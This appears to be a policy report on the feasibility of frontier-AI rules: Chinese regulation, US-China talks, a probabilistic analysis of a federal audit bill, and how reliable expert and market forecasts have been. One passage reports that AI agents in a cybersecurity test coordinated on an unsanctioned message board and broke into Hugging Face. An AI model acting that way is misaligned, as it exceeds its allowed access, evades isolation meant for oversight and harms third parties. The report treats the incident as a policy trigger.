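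China's regulation of AI has mostly been in the lenient phase. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argues that the 2023 measures and various local AI laws do little to protect the public and mainly help the industry by signalling official support. According to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, she worries that top leaders may recognise serious harm from AI only when it is too late to reverse.

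### One veto player or several?

Research on Chinese policymaking has long found that, even under one-party rule, policies face obstacles beyond getting the leadership's consent. If only that consent mattered, this analysis would be easy, because the win set would be whatever the leadership prefers to the status quo.

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's 1988 study of energy policy, *Policy Making in China*, found that ministries and provinces of equal rank could not give each other orders, so large projects needed their agreement, and any of them could hold it up. Officials had been arguing about the Three Gorges Dam, for example, since the 1950s. Susan Shirk's 1993 study of economic reform adds that leaders usually approved whatever their subordinates agreed on, and stepped in when the subordinates could not agree. China began drafting its competition law in 1994 but did not pass it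 until 2007, and three agencies then shared its enforcement for a decade.

A ministry's veto is weaker than a US president's because a rival can appeal to the leadership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict AI rule is worth 10 points to the CAC and that an appeal would use up time and goodwill worth 6 points. If the appeal has a 50% chance of success, its expected value is 5 points, which is less than the 6 it would use up, so the CAC should compromise. If Xi has just expressed alarm about AI and the chance rises to 90%, the expected value is 9 points, and the other ministries lose most of their power to object.

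The number of effective veto players therefore depends on how closely the leadership is following an issue. Xi personally directed China's zero-Covid policy and gave feedback on the plan to restrict private tutoring. In 2023 Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was managing AI rules in the same way, since state media had not credited him with directing them and the texts contained the compromises of ordinary bargaining. Xi has since become more visibly involved. In April 2025 he led a Politburo study session on AI and called for systems to warn of its risks and respond to emergencies.

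Outsiders can see very little of this process. Someone studying Congress can read votes, lobbying reports and rival drafts, but China usually publishes only the draft rules, and not the comments on them or the ministries' objections. Even the evidence about Xi's role in 2023 relies partly on what state media left out. An analyst can list the Chinese actors with some confidence, but any numerical score for their power would be mostly a guess.

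### Rules on frontier risks

Most of China's recent binding AI rules concern content and consumers. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated material. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for services that simulate human companionship. These rules treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, and University of Cologne researchers describe them as the first national regulation of their kind.

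Official documents discuss the dangers that concern AI safety researchers. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks without giving frontier developers specific duties. In 2023 the government said it would prepare a comprehensive AI law, but by 2025 the law was no longer in its legislative plan. A law covering every use of AI would affect many ministries, so each would have a reason to delay it.

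China, however, already has a form of approval before release. Companies must register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public, and the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The assessments for registration have focused on political and other harmful content. Sheehan argues that officials can reuse tools like this for later rules. Adding a test for help with biological weapons would be a much smaller step in China than creating a licensing system in the United States.

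Such a test would still miss some frontier risks. The 2023 measures exempt models that a developer has not offered to the public, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without registering it. Extending the measures to internal models would put the CAC in charge of research, where the science and industry ministries have a stronger claim to authority.

### Agreements need consent at home

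Governments negotiating over AI have to bargain with one another and with people at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of bargaining a two-level game in a 1988 article. At the first level, negotiators look for terms that both governments can sign. At the second, each government needs the consent of its veto players, the domestic actors who can block a deal. An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win sets overlap, meaning that some terms are acceptable to the veto players in both.

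A small win set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say the legislature will accept nothing more. If the win set is too small, though, no deal is possible, or the government signs one it cannot carry out. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that harmed the American economy or exempted developing countries such as China. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, but never asked the Senate to approve it.

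An AI treaty would face the same hurdle. The Senate would have to approve it by two-thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if all 100 vote, seven more than an ordinary bill needs to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but he might need a new law to impose its terms on companies, and a later president could abandon it. In China, the legislature's standing committee formally ratifies treaties, but the Party leadership would make the real decision, after advice from the military, the security services and the economic ministries.

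Talks can also change which policies are politically acceptable within each country. A credible Chinese offer to limit AI development would weaken Trump's argument that an American halt would help China, and a similar American offer would help Chinese officials who want stricter rules. But each government has reason to wait for the other to make the first offer.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

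During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American government calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in its statement because Trump dislikes the term "AI", while the Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue.

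Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

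These steps were progress, since Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, had described global discussions on AI governance as at a standstill. They were also the easiest to take, because an incident channel costs companies almost nothing and does not require either country to give up a capability. Bessent said that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the military agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead.

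The United States could offer to relax its export controls on chips in exchange for a limit, but this could anger Congress without winning much from Beijing. The administration tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and many members of Congress want to go further. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own.

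### Could either side check?

Verification may be the hardest part of any agreement. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States would probably object to Chinese inspectors for similar reasons.

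Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how intrusive inspections are. If American veto players would trust an agreement only with inspections of at least 6, and Chinese leaders would accept no more than 3, the win sets do not overlap. A new verification method that provided the same confidence at level 3 would make a deal possible, even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one such method in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the totals. A cap would limit the share that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and more computing power goes to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself,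 by about a year.

In a supplement to the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise research as something else. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing power, a company that reports using 15% for research might be using 21%. That would still be a large cut from 64%, but rivals might not tolerate the uncertainty. The auditors would also need access to companies' records, a much bigger concession for a Chinese developer facing foreign auditors than for an American one facing domestic auditors.

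Alternatively, the United States could go first. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with domestic limits and then seeking an international agreement. It argues that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal from. This argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. If most of it is independent, a one-year American pause could let China take the lead.

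### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Companies are also discussing limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles, "evolving limits" on superintelligence and proof of sufficient safeguards before companies pass each threshold.

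OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress towards such thresholds using perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score means better prediction. Each company could promise not to go below a certain score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Publishing the scores would show competitors where a company stands, but Pachocki judged that shared safety measures were more urgent, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

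Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that this one could support a limit by itself. Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could obey the limit and make its models much more capable. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

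The exchange matters politically because frontier developers could be among the strongest opponents of a limit. If the leading American companies accepted one, a president could more easily offer the same terms to China. But Brockman has also helped finance the campaign network that wants light regulation. A company gives up little by endorsing principles without numbers or penalties, and Downes dismisses these as a "fancy" way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI's support for a bill that would let a regulator set and enforce the thresholds would be better evidence that it accepts a limit.

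Neither proposal binds Chinese developers. Chinese developers would lose little at first from a threshold set near the American frontier, since they would not reach it for some time, and they could catch up while the leading American developers waited. Many American officials would object to a limit for that reason.

If there is no major AI disaster, the chance that the United States and China agree to a binding, verified limit on frontier AI development before January 2029 is probably below 3%. The chance of a joint statement that some limits are necessary, with no means of checking them, is perhaps 25%. It is higher because Trump and Xi could issue such a statement without asking anyone to give anything up.

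Chatham House expects durable international rules may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes worse than cooperating. But a crisis could also make agreement harder. If someone used a Chinese model to attack an American power grid, Congress might demand sanctions instead of talks. The new incident channel could help by letting each government explain what had happened before the other decided how to respond.

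## What does a full analysis of one proposal look like?

A full analysis of a proposal to make frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year would estimate whether the United States could adopt the requirement by the end of 2028, and whether it would work and last. As an illustration, Congress might have about a 6% chance of passing a separate audit bill that offers Republicans nothing in return. If the bill also replaced a few state laws, and its supporters also tried to pass the requirement through the annual defence bill, the chance would rise to about 30%. The chance that the audits would also work and last is less than half of that.

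### The question and the present rules

The analyst asks what would have to change for Congress to require annual audits. Whaites and colleagues advise keeping the question neutral, so the analyst doesn't ask why Congress won't stand up to AI companies.

The analyst also has to define success. Here, adoption means that a binding federal statute exists by 31 December 2028. Implementation means that, within two years of enactment, most developers the statute covers have published an audit by someone with full access to their records. Durability means the audits are still taking place four years after enactment.

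The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require every "large" developer to hire a third party each year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. This annual check is the proposal analyzed here. Under a separate duty, the very largest developers would also need a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, with a report at least every six months.

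No federal law requires either kind of review. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), President Trump called their accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

Congress's failure to act has more to do with preemption than with outside review, which was in every version of the bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The June draft combined twice-yearly audits with a freeze on state laws, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

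### Eight actors

The table weights each actor by power and salience, and all the scores are judgements. On the position scale, 0 means no federal requirement. At 25, a company must hire an auditor but can keep the results private. At 50, it must publish a summary of an annual audit. At 75, a licensed verifier judges whether the company's safeguards are adequate, and at 100 the company cannot release a model without the verifier's approval.

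| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | Can veto; signed an accord that includes auditors, but rejects limits on AI; deals with the companies in person |
| Senate Republicans | 25 | 90 | 0.3 | 27 | Can block a bill with 41 votes; a few want federal testing; their leaders have given AI little floor time |
| Congressional Democrats | 65 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | Control both chambers from January; two of their bills rely on outside verifiers; have many other priorities |
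| OpenAI | 45 | 60 | 0.8 | 48 | Backs a federal audit requirement, but its president funds a campaign for light rules |
| Anthropic | 55 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | Supported the Illinois law; gave $20 million to a group that wants safeguards |
| Opposed investors and trade groups | 10 | 60 | 0.8 | 48 | Objected to the Illinois audits; spend heavily on elections |
| Safety groups | 80 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 | Want mandatory, public oversight; work on little else |
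| The public | 70 | 60 | 0.2 | 12 | Prefers required review to voluntary review; few people vote on AI |

OpenAI is the hardest to score. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported the bill's audit requirement in September, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for such a federal mandate. But he endorsed only parts of the bill, and the company has given no sign that it wants verifiers to have power over releases.

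The safety groups score well above 50 because they want the public to see the results. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework behind his voluntary reviews of frontier models. The public's score is inferred from related poll questions. The AI Policy Institute found that 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release, but people may feel differently about audits.

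The weights add up to 295. Added in order from the lowest position, they pass half that total at OpenAI's position, 45. The balance of forces therefore favours something close to an annual audit with a published summary.

The veto players might still refuse it. When the status quo is 0, an actor accepts anything up to twice its own ideal, so on these scores Senate Republicans would accept up to 50 but Trump only up to 40. He would sign a law that made companies keep their promise to hire auditors, but reject one that made them publish the results each year. If his ideal is 30 instead, he would accept up to 60 and sign the second law too. Most of the remaining work therefore concerns Trump's position.

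### What would change the decisive votes?

Trump's record is mixed. The accord he signed leaves room for a later law. But in May he cancelled an order on voluntary model reviews, and the one he signed in June was lighter, with a review period of 30 days instead of 90. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes *Politico* calling the change a victory for the industry.

Delay seems to bother him more than inspection does. An annual audit wouldn't delay releases, so it should be easier for him to accept than a rule that makes companies wait before each one. He might also sign the bill if a company publicly broke its promise to him, if the bill overrode some state laws, or if its sponsors let him present it as his own accord written into law.

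The Republican senators who could provide the last votes needed to overcome a filibuster mostly need to know that Trump will not attack them. Some Republicans already see an electoral reason to act. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast, according to Hashim and colleagues. Similar statements from several Republican senators would be good evidence that support in the Senate is growing.

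Democratic leaders are decisive because any bargain needs their agreement. They might give up some state powers if state attorneys general could enforce the federal law. They would be less willing if Illinois's audits go well when they begin in 2028, since they would then be giving up something that works.

An analyst should write down such conditions before the events, and how much each would change the estimate. The first test is on 31 December, when all six companies should have an auditor.

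### The chance of adoption

A bill has to pass several stages, so the analyst multiplies conditional probabilities. Each figure is the chance of passing one stage *if* the bill has passed the stages before it:

P(law) = P(House) × P(Senate, given the House) × P(signature or override, given both)

For a separate bill that leaves state laws alone, illustrative values are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.063, or about 6%. House leaders have little reason to give floor time to a bill they expect to fail in the Senate, so the House figure may look low for a chamber that Democrats control.

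The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the other two at their central values.

| Stage | Central value | Plausible range | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passes the bill | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 4% to 9% |
| Senate passes it | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.6 | 3% to 11% |
| Trump signs, or Congress overrides him | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 2% to 17% |

Doubling any of the three figures doubles the result, but the president's figure matters most because it is the easiest to get badly wrong.

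The table understates Trump's importance, because Republican senators respond to him. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he endorses the bill before the Senate votes. If he does, the bill has an 80% chance of passing the Senate, and he then has a 95% chance of signing it. If he doesn't, it has a 30% chance of passing the Senate and then a 10% chance of becoming law. With a 60% chance of passing the House, the bill's overall chance is still about 6%. But if the chance of an endorsement rises to 50%, the overall chance rises to 24%. An analyst who raised only the last figure in the chain would miss most of that effect.

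Supporters could also add audits to one of the two defence bills that Congress will pass in 2027 and 2028. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that at least one chamber includes the requirement, a 0.3 chance that negotiators then keep it in the final text, and a 0.9 chance that the defence bill becomes law. This route would then have about an 11% chance of success. Getting the requirement through negotiations is the least likely step, since negotiators dropped both a chip measure and the preemption of state laws in 2025.

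If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.063) × (1 − 0.108) = 0.16

The two routes are not independent, because the same White House would resist both, so perhaps 14% is a fairer estimate of the overall chance of adoption. The second route more than doubles the chance of adoption, a larger gain than any realistic improvement in the House vote would bring.

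### Could anyone carry out the audits?

A shortage of suitable auditors could undermine the law, although the number required is small. If one audit took 12 specialists three months (these figures are invented), ten developers would need the equivalent of 30 full-time specialists. But many of the people who understand frontier safety work for the developers or for organisations the developers pay.

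The July bill would bar auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and ban fees that depend on the audit's result. It would also let a firm qualify by contracting with technical experts, so a large accounting firm could supply the procedures and bring in a few specialists. The White House accord and the Illinois law should show whether this works, because both create demand for auditors before a federal law could take effect.

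If auditors are scarce, the bill's two duties would fail in different ways. The deadline for hiring a licensed verifier starts only once the government has licensed one with room for a new client, so if none were available, that duty would never begin. The annual audit has no such condition, so a developer that could not find a good auditor would face fines of up to $1 million a day and would probably hire whoever was available.

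Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the bill's plan to license competing verifiers because it lets them improve their methods. Competition should also attract more verifiers, though developers may choose the most lenient one. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified proved unsafe, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's advice. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says federal auditors would also report to Congress each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Neither safeguard applies to the annual auditors, who need no licence.

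Auditors could see unredacted records and question staff, but developers could make them read documents on site and forbid them to take notes. These restrictions would protect trade secrets but also make the findings harder for anyone else to check. A licensed verifier would have to report any serious limit on its access, while an annual auditor would only have to describe what it had reviewed. Congress could fix this by requiring annual auditors to report such limits too.

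The regulator is the weakest part of the design. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill creates the official in charge, an under secretary of commerce, in one line of its definitions. The bill provides no budget and no power to pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants, whereas the June draft authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts. The new official would have 180 days to write the rules while still recruiting the staff to draft them.

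That would hurt licensed verification much more than the annual audit. Developers would hire the annual auditors themselves and publish the results within 30 days, so these audits could begin even if the new office were late. A reasonable estimate of the probability that the proposal is implemented, if it is adopted, is 0.6.

### Would the audits last?

Repeal is unlikely, because it would need 60 votes in the Senate, but officials could weaken the law more quietly. The July bill lets the under secretary raise, but not lower, the size thresholds that decide which developers and models it covers. The thresholds are supposed to keep covering every developer that poses a catastrophic risk, but an under secretary who wanted fewer audits could interpret that requirement narrowly. Congress could also decline to fund the office each year.

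The law would have some defenders. State attorneys general who joined the scheme could sue a developer that skipped its audit, even if the federal government preferred not to. Auditing firms would also want to protect the income the law brings them. In Olson's terms, they would be a small group with a large stake, unlike the public. Given these pressures, an illustrative figure for durability is 0.7.

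### Designs that widen support

A bill's thresholds determine how many companies have reason to oppose it. The July bill requires annual audits of developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test excludes almost every start-up but includes a company that earns little and spends heavily from investors' money. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, backed the bill partly because it focused on a handful of companies.

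Under the July bill, audits would start a year after enactment, giving companies and auditors time to prepare. If Congress passed the bill in December 2028, the first audits would fall due under a new president, who might sympathise with companies asking for more time. The European Union's high-risk rules show that a duty can be vulnerable to political change before it takes effect. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a simple first audit within six months and a full one later.

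Safe harbours protect companies from legal penalties if they meet certain conditions. The bill contains a narrow one for statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith in its transparency reports. A broad one, such as immunity from lawsuits for any company that passes its audit, would gain developers' support but lose that of many Democrats. A compromise would spare a company from fines for a problem its auditor found if the company fixed it within 90 days. This would also make staff less afraid to speak openly to auditors.

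Compensation means paying the losers, and here the sums are small. If an audit cost $5 million, half of what the June draft authorised for the regulator would cover ten a year. OpenAI does not need the money, but a developer just above the threshold might. Public payment would also let the regulator choose the auditor, so companies could no longer reward a lenient one. Large developers might resist losing that choice more than they resist the cost of an audit.

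The trade most likely to change the outcome is preemption. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier AI, while keeping their general laws and their protections for children. Sponsors could return to preemption this narrow and add a clause that restores the states' powers if federal audits stop. Without that clause, a federal law could replace the Illinois audits, and no audits would remain if the federal ones later stopped.

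Suppose this package raises the House figure to 0.7, because leaders now have a bill that could become law, and also raises the Senate figure to 0.5 and the president's to 0.65. The separate bill then has a 23% chance of becoming law. Adding the defence bill brings the combined chance to 31%, or nearer 30% after allowing for the overlap between the routes. That matches the estimate for audits in the ranking of federal measures, which assumed that Democrats would consider such a deal. Multiplying by 0.6 for implementation and 0.7 for durability leaves about 13%.

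### Did the Hugging Face break-in open a policy window?

Crises can change these odds quickly. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, explains how using three "streams" that usually flow separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and changes in the national mood. A *policy window* opens when an event lets someone join all three. It soon closes, because attention moves on or a weaker response satisfies people.

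The American law on company audits is a good example of a scandal adding urgency to a bill that was already written. In June 2002, Senator Paul Sarbanes had a bill to regulate accounting firms, which were lobbying hard against it. On 25 June, months after the energy company Enron had collapsed, the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. The Senate passed the bill 97–0 on 15 July, and President George W. Bush signed the final version on 30 July.

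In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Audits were already on the agenda before the break-in. Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft on 4 June, and Illinois had enacted its audit law on 6 July. The break-in may have made companies and the White House more willing to accept audits. OpenAI endorsed a federal audit requirement in September, and two weeks later it and five other companies promised to hire auditors. In December the companies agreed to announce controls for the kind of failure that occurred at Hugging Face, "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems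 in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The timing does not prove the cause. OpenAI had supported the Illinois audits before the break-in became a political issue, and by late September experts were pointing to several hacking incidents, according to NPR. Trump also wanted to calm public fears before the midterm elections.

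The window for legislation barely opened in Congress. The House did not vote on any frontier safety bill before the election, and the FRONTIER Act had lost its Republican sponsor by December. The accord may even have helped to close the window by giving worried politicians evidence that the problem was being addressed. The break-in also cost far less than WorldCom's fraud, which destroyed many voters' savings.

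Annual audits are also an imperfect answer to the break-in. An auditor who arrives months later can check whether a company followed its own rules for isolating agents, but cannot stop an attack in progress. Supporters could tie audits more closely to events like the break-in by requiring an extra audit within 60 days of any serious incident. The July bill already defines such incidents, including loss of control of a model, and requires developers to report them within 72 hours.

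The political stream changes on 3 January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Another serious incident after that could matter much more than the one in July, mainly by making Trump more likely to endorse a bill. But if Trahan and Obernolte have not settled the preemption clause by then, they could spend the few weeks of attention after the incident arguing about state laws.

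## How reliable are feasibility judgements, and do they favour weak policies?

Experts and forecasters have so far been right that Congress would not pass an AI safety law, but some underestimated the states. The record is short, and it is hard to interpret because a pessimistic forecast can come true by leading supporters to give up. Judging measures by feasibility alone favours weak ones, since companies usually fight hardest against the rules that would cost them most. An analyst can correct for this by estimating a measure's chances and benefits separately.

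### A panel of 24 experts

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the most direct test of expert opinion on the subject. In January and February 2025 their employer, the American research organisation RAND, asked 24 US experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of measure, to find out which would do most to make developers prevent catastrophes such as cyberattacks, biological attacks or loss of human control.

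RAND used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. They can change their minds without embarrassment, and a senior or talkative member has less chance to dominate. This panel went through three rounds.

The experts were not very optimistic about anything on the list. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising categories. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that decision-makers concentrate on measures that do not need the federal government.

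By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They may have learned from one another's objections or moved towards the majority view. They may also have been reacting to the news, since Donald Trump took office on 20 January and revoked President Biden's AI order the same day. A second panel that rated the measures three times without seeing anyone else's answers would have helped separate these explanations. Without one, the growing agreement is weak evidence that the experts were getting closer to the truth.

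*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey from the same winter, seems to contradict RAND's panel, but the two judged different things. The survey asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce risk and was *technically* feasible, and independent audits before a model's release ranked among the top three. RAND's panel judged laws and policies. Auditors may be able to examine a model even if no legislature will make a company let them in, so a campaigner and a lobbyist could both quote experts to support opposite conclusions about whether audits are feasible.

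### What happened after the panel

Illinois made annual independent audits mandatory in July 2026, 17 months after the panel finished, and OpenAI backed a federal requirement that September. Anyone who read the panel's ratings as a forecast that mandatory audits would make no progress would have been wrong.

However, the experts rated desirability as well as feasibility. An expert who thought audits would become a box-ticking exercise could have given them a low rating and been unsurprised when Illinois adopted them, and might even feel vindicated by the Illinois audits' narrow scope. No audits have taken place under the law yet, so it provides no evidence about whether they work.

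The panel's strongest doubts were about the federal government, and Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law. The experts were considering a period that runs until at least 2030, so it is too early to tell whether they were right. Romanosky and colleagues also concluded that progress might depend on states and voluntary measures. Events in 2025 and 2026, including the White House accord, fit that conclusion quite well.

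The experts' growing scepticism has held up least well, because they became more pessimistic shortly before several AI safety measures became easier to pass. Within two years, three states had passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety practices, and a Republican had joined two Democrats on a draft bill that would let the government block a dangerous model.

### Forecasts with numbers

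Forecasters who give probabilities are easier to score. On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts instead.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 becomes law | 23%, before the governor's decision | No, vetoed |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 51%, late January 2025 | Yes, SB 53 |
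| New York passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 25%, late January 2025 | Yes, the RAISE Act |
| Congress passes an AI regulation law before 2026 | 5%, August 2025 | No |

The first figure comes from Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, where traders gave a 17% chance that he would sign the bill and a 6% chance that it would become law without his signature. The next two come from Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* and a related market, and the last comes from Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025).

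A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(*p* − *x*)²

Here *p* is the probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The four forecasts score about 0.05, 0.24, 0.56 and 0.00, for an average of 0.21. That is only slightly better than saying 50% every time, but four questions are far too few to judge a method. The New York forecast also accounts for most of the error. These markets can have very few traders. Only 17 people had traded on the California question by the time Manifold settled it.

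The doubts about New York were also more reasonable than the score implies, because Governor Hochul signed the law only after removing its ban on releasing unsafe models. If the question is whether "an AI safety law" will pass, the strong and weak versions both count as a yes.

Forecasts about Congress score well mainly because most bills fail, which makes the outcomes easy to predict. On RAND's forecasting platform, the estimated chance of a federal AI law before 2026 fell from 4% in May 2025 to 1% in mid-December (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which legislatures enacted almost 150, or about 12%. Someone with no expertise who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right about 88% of the time. Giving each bill a 12% chance would have produced a good average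 Brier score of about 0.11, but it would not have helped a campaigner decide which bill to support.

A base rate can also mislead when the case is unusual. Before the SB 1047 decision, the online discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* compared that forecast with a base rate of about 15% for vetoes. But few bills attract so much national attention or opposition from such a powerful industry. Manifold's traders, who at one point put the chance of a veto at 77%, were right to depart from that base rate.

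Small differences in wording can greatly change a forecast. In late January 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 41% chance that the US would "regulate AI development" by the end of the year. Three months later, the forecast for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was 4%. Some of the gap may reflect news, but RAND's question required a bill to pass both chambers and become law, while a looser question might count an executive order.

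Two longer-range forecasts remain open. In August 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029 at 35%, counting regulations and executive orders as well as laws. By November the estimate had fallen to 25%, according to Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* gave a 26% chance of a new federal safety requirement by statute or executive order that year. The Manifold question will probably resolve no, because less than a month is left and Trump's June order and the September accord are both voluntary.

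### When experts say "impossible"

The best long-run evidence on political forecasting is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which draws on more than 80,000 forecasts collected from 284 experts over nearly 20 years. About 15% of the events the experts considered impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they considered certain did not.

These figures are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that a bill has no chance of passing, though they can't be applied directly to bills, many of which do have almost no chance. Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who combined several. For example, someone who attributed every outcome in AI politics to industry money would have struggled to predict the Illinois law, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported.

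The experts also became less accurate the further ahead they forecast, and at about five years they did little better than chance. The RAND panel's doubts about federal action may prove correct, but it was looking five to ten years ahead, so Tetlock's results suggest giving those doubts much less weight than a forecast for the next session of Congress.

In later tournaments, Tetlock found that some people forecast much better than others. The better forecasters tended to start from a base rate, break a question into parts and revise their estimates often. An analyst of AI policy can do the same and publish the estimates so that others can score them.

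### Can pessimism make itself true?

The most serious objection to feasibility judgements is that they can be self-fulfilling, and even a perfect forecasting record would not answer it. In 2019 Senator Dianne Feinstein told young supporters of the Green New Deal, a large climate programme, that she knew what could pass the Senate. *Ignore All Arguments About What Is Politically Feasible* (Current Affairs, 2019) replied that such a plan fails partly because senators like her give up on it before trying to pass it.

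Scoring forecasts can reward an analyst whose forecast discourages a campaign. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing if ten organisations campaign for it and a 2% chance if they don't. If a respected analyst puts the chance at 2%, the organisations may stay away. The bill will then almost certainly fail, giving the analyst a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. If the analyst instead says 20% and the organisations campaign, the bill will still fail four times out of five, and each failure will give the analyst a worse score of 0.04.

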